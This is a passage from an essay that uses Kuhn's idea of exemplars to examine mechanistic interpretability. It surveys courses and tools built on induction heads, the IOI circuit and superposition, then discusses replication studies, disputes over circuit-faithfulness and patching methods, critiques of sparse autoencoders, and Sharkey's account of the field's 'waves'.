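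McDougall prefers topics that combine theory with coding, need little computing power and are active areas of research. The last criterion weakens the course as evidence of a shared paradigm, because it would bring in any fashionable topic. He left out what he calls causal tracing, partly because it was no longer very active and partly because he thought students would find it unsatisfying to carefully carry out an exact algorithm. His example, a bracket classifier studied at Redwood Research, suggests that he meant causal scrubbing, which tests a proposed circuit by swapping in activations from inputs that should be equivalent if the proposal is right. If so, the course omits one of the stricter ways to check a circuit.

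### Other courses and a survey

Universities also teach the three results. Three Cambridge students reproduced the main findings of the toy model for a poster, including the phase change and the geometric arrangements. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* covers the classes of heads in the IOI circuit and the standards for judging it: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In Goodfire's *AP293 guest lectures*, Jack Merullo spends less than three minutes on induction heads, "a classic motif", and then 36 minutes on the motifs in the IOI circuit. In *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) has students trace computations through transformers with up to two layers. The lecture's key references include the induction-heads paper, but not the IOI study or the toy model.

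Induction heads come closest to being a standard problem. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* makes them core material and IOI optional.

Counting courses would exaggerate the agreement, because many draw on ARENA. The BlueDot unit uses its exercises. A learner following a separate curriculum by Jacob Hilton reports in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* that the exercise took about eight hours, mostly spent on ARENA's material. Poncini (2024) also credits the ARENA tutorial in *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*, a talk at Aalto University. A blogger at Fruit of Preterition credits it too, and wrote new exercises that end with designing an induction head. The solver decides what information each head reads and writes but doesn't have to choose any weights.

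The survey by Barez and colleagues is a different kind of teaching material. It returns to induction heads as a case study in three chapters:

- The chapter on features describes SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. Some of the features match what induction heads do, and the survey suggests that the heads are only part of a computation spread across many components.
- The chapter on circuits explains how the previous-token head supplies what the induction head needs.
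- The chapter on training explains why the smeared-key experiment was necessary. Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model now needs it, but not that the head's formation gave the model its ability.

A physics textbook might similarly use the pendulum twice, once to teach forces and once to teach energy. Induction heads also still raise open questions. Barez and colleagues report that in controlled settings many heads gradually acquire induction-like behaviour, and that the sudden jump comes from adding up their contributions.

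These case studies explain solved problems but don't include exercises. The survey comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers, so readers can practise, but running a finished notebook is easier than filling in missing code.

### GPT-2 small by default

Neel Nanda worked on the induction-head papers at Anthropic. After he left, he was frustrated by the lack of open tools for examining models' internals, and in 2022 he released TransformerLens, a library that stores a model's activations as it runs and lets users change them. It now supports more than 9,000 models, but the first example in its documentation still loads GPT-2 small. The documentation recommends three ARENA tutorials in particular, which cover building GPT-2 from scratch, finding induction heads, and replicating the IOI study.

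One of the library's demonstration notebooks works through IOI in GPT-2 small. Nanda describes its code as "easy to copy and paste into your own projects" for other tasks and models. Someone who copies the notebook and replaces the sentences about Mary and John also adopts its experimental setup, which uses paired prompts and a logit difference as the score. If the new task has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, little else has to change.

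This makes the first test harder to apply. Hanna and colleagues visibly adapted the IOI study to the greater-than task because the original measure did not fit. When ready-made code fits, a later paper may show no adaptation, and we can't tell whether its authors understood the template or just followed the steps.

Software can also standardize details that nobody chose for scientific reasons. Older versions of TransformerLens slightly changed each model's weights when loading it, so the activations differed from those of the unmodified model. Version 3 leaves the weights unchanged by default but has a compatibility mode for people who need the old activations.

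The shared library, TransformerLens, makes some earlier evidence less independent than it looked. The study of Python docstrings has no author in common with the IOI paper, but it appears in the TransformerLens gallery of eight pieces of research done with the library, as does the automated search method ACDC. Nanda is an author of five of the eight.

### Two lists of problems

Nanda also wrote a glossary for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which explains the word "circuit" partly with a list of well-understood examples, including induction and IOI. Kuhn thought people learn to apply a term this way, by seeing new cases as similar to ones they already know.

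In 2022, Nanda began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts aimed mainly at beginners. He graded the problems from A, which a beginner might solve in a few days to two weeks after some preparation, to D, which still needed substantial planning. Jay Bailey then compiled the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Kuhn held that scientists working within a paradigm can assume their puzzles have solutions, and Nanda assumed much the same when he estimated how long the easier problems would take.

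Nanda uses the three results to introduce four of the series' nine categories. He uses induction heads to motivate work on tiny language models and on training. For superposition, he asks whether information about word position in GPT-2 gets its own dimensions, as the toy model predicts for the most important features. For techniques, he notes that backup name movers in the IOI circuit make deleting heads a less reliable experiment, and asks whether there are also backup induction heads.

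The last two are good puzzles in Kuhn's sense. One involves looking for a result from an artificial network in a specified part of a language model, and the other involves looking for the equivalent of an awkward discovery about one circuit in another circuit. The three results were prominent in the list, but the remaining categories came from other sources, such as modular addition, image classifiers and game-playing agents.

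In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems, and gave sparse autoencoders as an example of what was missing. He did not say that researchers had solved the old problems, so a shift in attention explains at least part of the change. That is consistent with researchers following a fashion, although work on sparse autoencoders grew out of a strategy proposed in the superposition paper.

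*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) organises its problems differently, beginning with the field's purpose, which it describes as accomplishing "concrete scientific and engineering goals". It covers the shortcomings of current methods, possible applications, and social and philosophical questions. Superposition still has a direct role because it is the reason for using sparse dictionaries, and many of the open problems concern the faults of those dictionaries. Induction heads and the IOI circuit appear mainly as examples of past work.

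The comparison has two weaknesses. A list for beginners starts from small solved cases, while a review for the whole field does not have to. The lists also share people. The later one has 29 authors, including Nanda, Arthur Conmy, who worked on the IOI study, and Tom McGrath, who solved the two-feature case of the toy model. Those who knew the three results best no longer built most of their agenda around them. This is stronger evidence against the results as a continuing source of puzzles than against their use as models for solutions.

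### Teachers and cheap models

Much of this material comes from a few people. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host said Nanda was producing resources to help build the field. Nanda later co-wrote the study that tested SAEs on IOI and the one that introduced transcoder circuits. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the docstring study and posts on the forum as StefanHex, produced a tutorial as part of a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He promised readers they could get up to speed with practical research on transformer circuits in one weekend.

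Kuhn expected teachers to pass exemplars on to students, so mentorship by itself is consistent with his account. The competing explanation is that students work on whatever their mentors choose, and that another result would have served them just as well.

The other explanation for this reuse is convenience. GPT-2 small runs in a free online notebook, and *Useful starting code for interpretability* advises beginners to copy an existing notebook, run it unchanged and then start tweaking it. Rabin Adhikari could carry out *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* alone because the models have at most a few attention heads. Convenience explains very well why researchers reuse the same settings. It explains less about OpenAI's sparse transformers, which are expensive to train. Gao and colleagues could have chosen almost any task and standard,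 but they still checked their circuits in much the same way as the IOI study.

Researchers can now test the convenience explanation with TransformerLens, since switching to another supported model usually takes a small code change. If convenience explains the reuse, they should abandon GPT-2 small as larger models become cheap to run, and abandon the old form of explanation whenever an easier one appears. If the three results are exemplars, researchers may change models but should keep posing and solving problems in the same form.

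To test the influence of mentorship, we could follow former students for several years after they leave. We would expect those who had only adopted a mentor's topic to take up their next supervisor's way of working. We could also compare them with researchers who entered the field without using ARENA and have never written a paper with Nanda, McDougall or the original teams.

An experiment could test Kuhn's claim more directly. Two groups of beginners would spend the same number of hours with the same teachers and software. One group would rework the IOI study, while the other would learn the rules of patching and practise the code without ever seeing a complete circuit. Both would then explain a new behaviour, such as the greater-than task. Judges who did not know which group each person was in would score whether they chose suitable contrasting prompts and a suitable measure. The first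 group should score higher if Kuhn is right, but about the same as the second if mentorship and convenience explain the reuse of examples. If the success rates were 60% and 30%, about 42 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

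## Experiments that tested whether the findings hold elsewhere

People who learn interpretability by reworking old problems also learn the published answers. Other researchers have since checked those answers in larger models, on new prompts and with different measurements, and found several partly wrong. How people responded is relevant to the fourth test for telling an exemplar from a fashion, which is whether researchers treat its failures as puzzles to solve or abandon it when it disappoints them.

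### Which heads learn from examples

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Most later work instead measures few-shot learning, which is how well a model learns a task from worked examples in the prompt.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran few-shot tests on two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. One task was to label a letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored as follows.

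| Intervention | 1% of heads | 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Remove the top induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Block only their induction attention | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Remove random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

One per cent of this model's heads is only about ten. For the third row, Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads running but stopped them attending to labels, colons and line breaks that had followed similar tokens. This did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. It did more damage in InternLM2-20B, where blocking this attention in 3% of heads cut accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when they removed the heads.

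Exact copying can't solve every task in these experiments. In one, a fruit followed by an animal gets one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets the other. The examples don't include the words in the question, so a model asked about "mango shark" can't look up an earlier "mango". Removing induction heads that made up 3% of all heads cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while removing random heads cut it to 98.3%. On a more ordinary task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1% of heads eliminated 64% of the model's gain from seeing examples, compared with 12% for random heads.

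Crosbie and Shutova point out that their method can't show whether induction heads are the *only* mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with another candidate, heads that carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Two other groups had already found such heads. Adding the vector for "give the antonym" to a model's activations can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

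To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task. In prompts where the answers had been shuffled among the examples to make them useless, they replaced the head's output with its stored average and measured how much the model's output for the right answer rose. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by this score barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads. Seven models had no overlap and the rest had 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

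Because of this correlation, a researcher who removes heads with high induction scores may also remove heads that carry function vectors, and then wrongly attribute the loss of accuracy to induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

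The measure used by Olsson and colleagues gave the opposite order in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although their lead shrank as models grew.

Yin and Steinhardt think that earlier ablations removed heads that do both jobs. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment does not rule this out, because a head that works out the task from earlier labels would also fail if it could not attend to them. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the labels "Foo" and "Bar" are always in the prompt and can be copied, but Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a collection in which many answers, such as the capital of a new country, do not appear in any example.

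Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but none of the final induction heads had started as function-vector heads. They guessed that induction heads might help function-vector heads form, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

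In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters each on the same text, but for one of them they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. They counted a token as predictable if it had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. When "D", "urs", "leys" appears a second time, they ignore the second "urs" and "leys" but usually not the second "D". This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

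After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, while the altered model did so 13.3% of the time. A control model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In the altered model, only one did, and the usual sudden jump did not occur.

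The altered model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require an answer the model cannot simply copy, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's small lead came partly from copying, because some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in another example. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The altered model had also developed function-vector heads.

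So strong induction heads that form suddenly are not necessary for this kind of learning. Weak ones might still be necessary, since the altered training did not remove induction completely. The absolute scores are also low, and the main comparison uses only one training run per model, though two more pairs of runs and a larger pair showed similar trends.

The experiment also explains why the 2022 measure jumped so sharply. Induction could predict nearly a third of the training tokens, so a model's predictions late in a text suddenly improve a lot when it learns to copy. When Şahin and colleagues computed the measure only at positions where copying does not help, the jump disappeared even in the ordinary model. Olsson and colleagues had also found that ablating most of the other heads raised the measure, apparently because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain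 from context.

The two-head circuit and its sudden formation in ordinary training both hold up in these experiments. So does the narrower claim that induction heads do the copying that makes later tokens easier to predict. The popular, broader claim that induction heads explain how large models learn tasks from examples looks wrong for tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

Researchers responded to this failure by studying the same heads further. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads in three more models and finds the same split. The models that grew in depth during training or reused their layers in a loop relied more on induction heads than the baseline did. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into those that write the task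 and those that cancel it, and relates the latter to the negative heads in the IOI circuit.

Şahin and colleagues' experiment also follows the form of the 2022 smeared-key experiment, which made induction easier. Şahin and colleagues instead made induction nearly useless and checked whether in-context learning would still develop. They used the form of the original argument to reject part of its conclusion, which is better evidence that the original work serves as an exemplar than another confirmation would be.

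### The IOI circuit in a larger model and on a second task

Wang and colleagues explained one behaviour of GPT-2 small, so critics asked whether such work reveals anything beyond the task studied. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first repeated the path patching on GPT-2 Medium. They found all the components of the original circuit, but the negative name movers behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names and work against the right answer. The one in GPT-2 Medium, which was the most important head in the circuit, helps by attending only to the repeated name and lowering its logit.

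Merullo and colleagues then tested GPT-2 Medium on a task called Colored Objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

The circuit Merullo and colleagues found begins and ends like the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In between, the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from one of the names, whereas this circuit uses "content gatherer" heads to collect information from the question and direct the mover heads' attention. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the model's attention from the final position to the key words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for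 three colours.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" found that 25 of the 32 attention heads in either the IOI circuit or the Colored Objects circuit belong to both, an overlap of 78%. The figure depends on the choice to include only the top 2% of heads at each stage, and the paper acknowledges having no exact way to measure overlap. The overlap is still surprisingly high for two tasks with so little in common on the surface.

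The model's errors on Colored Objects provided a better test. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues predicted from the IOI circuit that the movers would choose correctly if those heads sent a cleaner signal. They adjusted four heads in the middle layers, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone is not very surprising, since they designed the adjustment to help, but later heads also responded as they expected from the IOI circuit, which is more informative. This meets the first test for template reuse, because they used one solved problem to explain, and then repair, the model's failures on another.

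### Prompts that should defeat the published algorithm

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed discards every repeated name and outputs the one that is left, so it has no name to output if both names occur twice in the prompt. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) built such prompts, which they called DoubleIO, by inserting a short sentence like "Mary was happy" just before John hands over the drink. Their TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time.

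The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names for the whole model and for the published circuit.

| Prompts | Whole model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On DoubleIO prompts, the model still gives "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John" (e^2.12 ≈ 8.3), so it cannot be following the three steps as written. The circuit performs even better than the model, which counts against it because a circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behavior, including its weaker performance on these prompts.

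Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the way researchers test the circuit. The circuit's definition specifies positions as well as heads, and it includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so on a DoubleIO prompt the circuit never receives the information that "Mary" is repeated too. In the whole model, one of the inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends mostly to "John", which leads to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the subject's second mention. It makes no difference on the original prompts, which repeat only one name.

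They then looked for a circuit that handles the new prompts. Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's score on DoubleIO to 77% of the model's, and restoring twenty brought it to 78% on TripleIO. When they repeated the path patching on these prompts, the most important heads were the same. They report that the DoubleIO circuit shares 92% of its connections with the original, but this overlap was bound to be high because they built the DoubleIO circuit by adding ten connections to the original 110.

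The list of heads held up much better than the algorithm did. Nainani and colleagues found that one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and that the model does better when that name is the right answer. This may be part of what the model does instead of following the algorithm, but they left the rest of the mechanism to later work.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

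S2 Hacking is one case of a more general problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single connection, or a complete path from input to output
- what to put in its place
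- at which token positions to do so
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, including the IOI, greater-than, docstring and ACDC papers, no two had made the same methodological choices. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads.

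In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show that the measured faithfulness of the 26-head IOI circuit depends on what replaces everything outside it. Faithfulness was 0.96 when they used averages and 0.64 when they used values from another prompt with three different names. An average keeps what all the prompts have in common and removes what varies. Values from a single prompt also introduce particular wrong names, which probably interfere with the circuit's heads.

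A score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test. Miller and colleagues also argue that the ablation method partly determines the task the circuit has to perform, so there may be no single best circuit for "the IOI task". They recommend that researchers state their claims more precisely.

The choice of faithfulness cut-off can also reverse which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the IOI circuits of a standard model and one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to mislead a model. The standard model's circuit needed fewer connections at 70% faithfulness (512 versus 1,000) but more at 95% (16,000 versus 2,000). The paper treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to be a circuit, a reasonable rule that the original IOI circuit, at 87%, would only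 just have passed.

These critics accept that a circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour when researchers disable the rest of the model. They object that the original papers did not define this standard precisely enough. Under the second test, criticism of this kind counts in favour of treating a paper as an exemplar.

### A dispute about patching directions

Activation patching usually replaces the whole output of a component. If features are directions, a researcher will want to patch only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a single direction can produce an illusion, in which the model behaves as if a feature had changed even though the patch works through a route the model does not normally use.

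A tiny network from the dispute shows how. It has one input x, three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output

2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third contributes to the output.

Suppose x = 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we want the network to behave as if x were 5, when they would be (5, 0, 5). We patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the original values gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we wanted. But the patch gets this output by using a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. The third unit, which carries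 x to the output, doesn't change.

Makelov and colleagues reported illusions of this kind in GPT-2, including on the IOI task. They asked for further evidence that the model really uses a patched direction, but did not conclude that researchers should give up patching directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted that such cases occur but rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the main method for learning which direction to patch. Their first objection concerns the test for an illusion, which splits a direction into a part that the next layer ignores and a remainder, then patches along the remainder alone. If the effect is much smaller than when patching along the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory.

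Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit, which is clearly the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

This counterexample depends on whether each part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does this, and they expect it to make the problem worse. But if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) and patch along it, the output goes all the way to 5, and the correct direction passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. This network is therefore too simple to settle the argument.

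Wu and colleagues' second objection is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had looked in the MLP layers for a direction that represents which name comes first in the IOI task. Patching it produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues, who report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on a different model, read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how much the patch reduced the average logit difference, which can fall a long way without changing many answers.

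The two sides agree on what the patch does but disagree about whether a route the model does not normally use is part of an explanation. Both sides kept working on the subject. Makelov and colleagues later computed directions for the names and their order in the IOI circuit, and these directions control the model far more reliably. Geiger helped lead the later benchmark in which distributed alignment search did best. Wu and colleagues credited their critics with pushing the field forward.

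### Whether circuits explain mistakes

Zhang and colleagues counted only 884 mistakes by GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that answered every prompt correctly would therefore agree with the model more than 99% of the time while reproducing none of its mistakes. For this reason, they scored the prompts the model got right separately from those it got wrong. The table covers ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep. All the scores use average values for everything outside the circuit.

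| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published IOI circuit | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The gap also appears when mistakes are common, so their rarity cannot fully explain it. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 gave wrong answers to 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80% of the model's right answers but only 54% of its wrong ones. Another possible explanation is that mistakes tend to be close calls, which any disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close right answers, the gap shrank in several settings but persisted for all the IOI circuits. One docstring circuit showed no such gap, reproducing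 69% of the model's mistakes and 66% of its right answers.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the IOI circuit by adding 63 heads at particular positions, selected to reproduce the model's mistakes without spoiling the right answers. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75% of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the gain.

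Most of the recovered mistakes came from the object in the sentence. The added heads pass on information about the object, which changes how the inhibition heads read the repeated name. The name movers then copy the wrong name. When the researchers replaced the information about an object such as "bone" with information about "snack", the circuit gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 newly recovered mistakes. This fits Moghadasi and Ghaderi's finding that GPT-2 small nearly always fails when the object is "the keys".

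The published circuit fails this stricter test badly, and Wang and colleagues had already reported that it failed the strictest form of their own completeness test. Failing by its own standards weakens the circuit as an exemplar, but the damage is limited because researchers can use the same standards to guide further work. Nainani and colleagues added connections, Zhang and colleagues added heads, and both groups could measure the improvement. Their explanations still rely on the original inhibition heads and name movers. This resembles the long effort to correct Newton's figure for the moon's perigee, except that nobody has yet produced a complete account. An account that needs 63 additions to a circuit of 26 heads is also becoming hard for a person to follow.

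### Sparse autoencoders against simple controls

Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. This may be because text itself has sparse structure, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words, and a random network preserves some of it for an SAE to find. The features of a trained network may still be more meaningful, but researchers can't tell from the usual scores.

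In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs for one layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than newer TopK SAEs. They concluded that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations and should not be read as a list of the features the model really uses.

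This result counts against SAEs by one of the method's own standards. SAEs had recovered the true directions in synthetic data, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge hoped that agreement between dictionaries would indicate when the method was working on a real model.

Another way to judge SAEs is by their usefulness, since they can help even if their features are somewhat arbitrary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They used 113 datasets and focused on conditions that should favour SAEs, such as very little data or wrong labels. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best one each time brought no consistent improvement.

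In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

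*AxBench* (2025), led by Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of the reply about illusions, compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. On two Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did worse at detecting concepts than very simple methods, such as subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

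Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov disputed the verdict on steering in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025). People usually label an SAE feature by the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a concept need not make the model produce it. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two to three times and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Their work passes the fourth test because they found a specific fault and repaired it with the same tools. The repair does not help with detection or with the disagreement between random seeds.

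Many of the critics had helped develop SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who led the work on gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the probing study and the Google DeepMind report. Fashion does not easily explain why they published evidence against their own tools. But the team also said in the report that it would give fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority, and no re-test of induction heads or the IOI circuit led to a similar shift away from the work. Researchers who find a gap in the IOI circuit can measure whether a repair has worked by comparing the circuit with the whole model, but when two SAEs disagree, they have no way to tell which, if either, has found the model's own features.

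## What researchers say about the field, and what they chose to work on

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of fundamental work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, some researchers took it as a sign of wider trouble. Lee Sharkey, who had led the first tests of SAEs on synthetic data, wrote in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the team's report seemed to be "the straw that broke the camel's back". His post describes the history of interpretability using Kuhn's stages of normal science, crisis and paradigm shift.

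### A framework inherited from neuroscience

People often describe mechanistic interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic concepts and methods. Sharkey argues that it never was, because it took nearly all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that explains thinking by networks of simple units. By 1990 connectionists already held that a network can spread a representation over many neurons and add several representations together. Interpretability researchers collect the texts that most activate a neuron, much as in 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for what made a brain cell fire. Both fields also use ablation, which means disabling a part to see what stops working. Neuroscientists do this by cooling or burning part of a brain. The fields also have similar standards for what counts as a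 finding. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and machine-learning researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

Within this framework, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, a researcher could contribute just by showing that a deep network contained structure that people could understand. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis, because they have no single meaning to report. The superposition paper of 2022 opened the second wave, and SAEs followed. Sharkey thinks the second wave is now in a crisis of its own. These are the problems he lists:

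- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. He suspects that many of the other difficulties follow from this.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions. A model may arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two numbers to describe, and researchers have no general way to find such features or tell where one ends.
- Features form geometric patterns that the theory does not explain. The toy model's pentagons come from reducing interference, which gives no reason for weekdays to lie in order.
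- Small dictionaries miss features, and the features in large ones can be broken down further.
- Features split and absorb one another, so sparsity may be the wrong thing to optimise.
- Researchers have several ways of handling a representation that spans layers or attention heads, and these do not fit together.
- SAEs have given mixed results on practical tasks.

Sharkey proposes parameter decomposition, which his own team develops, as a solution. It would treat mechanisms as basic and define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The components have to add up to the original weights, so researchers can't keep adding ever sparser ones, and Sharkey therefore expects less splitting. He also argues that no mechanism can be missing. But he says these ideas are early and do not yet amount to a third wave.

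In the comments, Adam Shai rewrote part of the post with activations in place of parameters, to show that the same reasoning could make the current approach sound like a new paradigm. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a paradigm, and that it naturally resembles the second wave because he designed it to solve the second wave's problems.

Another reader questioned the claim about missing mechanisms. If researchers can interpret components that make up most of the weights, they can count the rest as one more component. All the components then add up exactly to the weights, however little anyone understands the last one, so meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee a complete explanation.

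A third reader asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms each need the full value of the same weight. If the weight is 2, two components of 2 add up to 4, so the method has to merge the mechanisms or add a correcting component of −2. Neither would be a natural description of the network. Experiments on larger models could settle this objection by showing whether networks contain such mechanisms.

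A reader with a background in neuroscience doubted that mechanistic interpretability inherited its ideas from that field. Many of the ideas on Sharkey's list date from a period when the same people often worked on both brains and AI, and researchers in nearly every experimental science raise or lower something to see what changes. The objection is strong because a framework that includes so much ordinary scientific practice would fit almost any new field. Sharkey concedes that the choice of parent field is subjective. He says mechanistic interpretability could validly be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning, so the claim in his title holds under only one of two reasonable classifications.

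### No paradigm, or no good one

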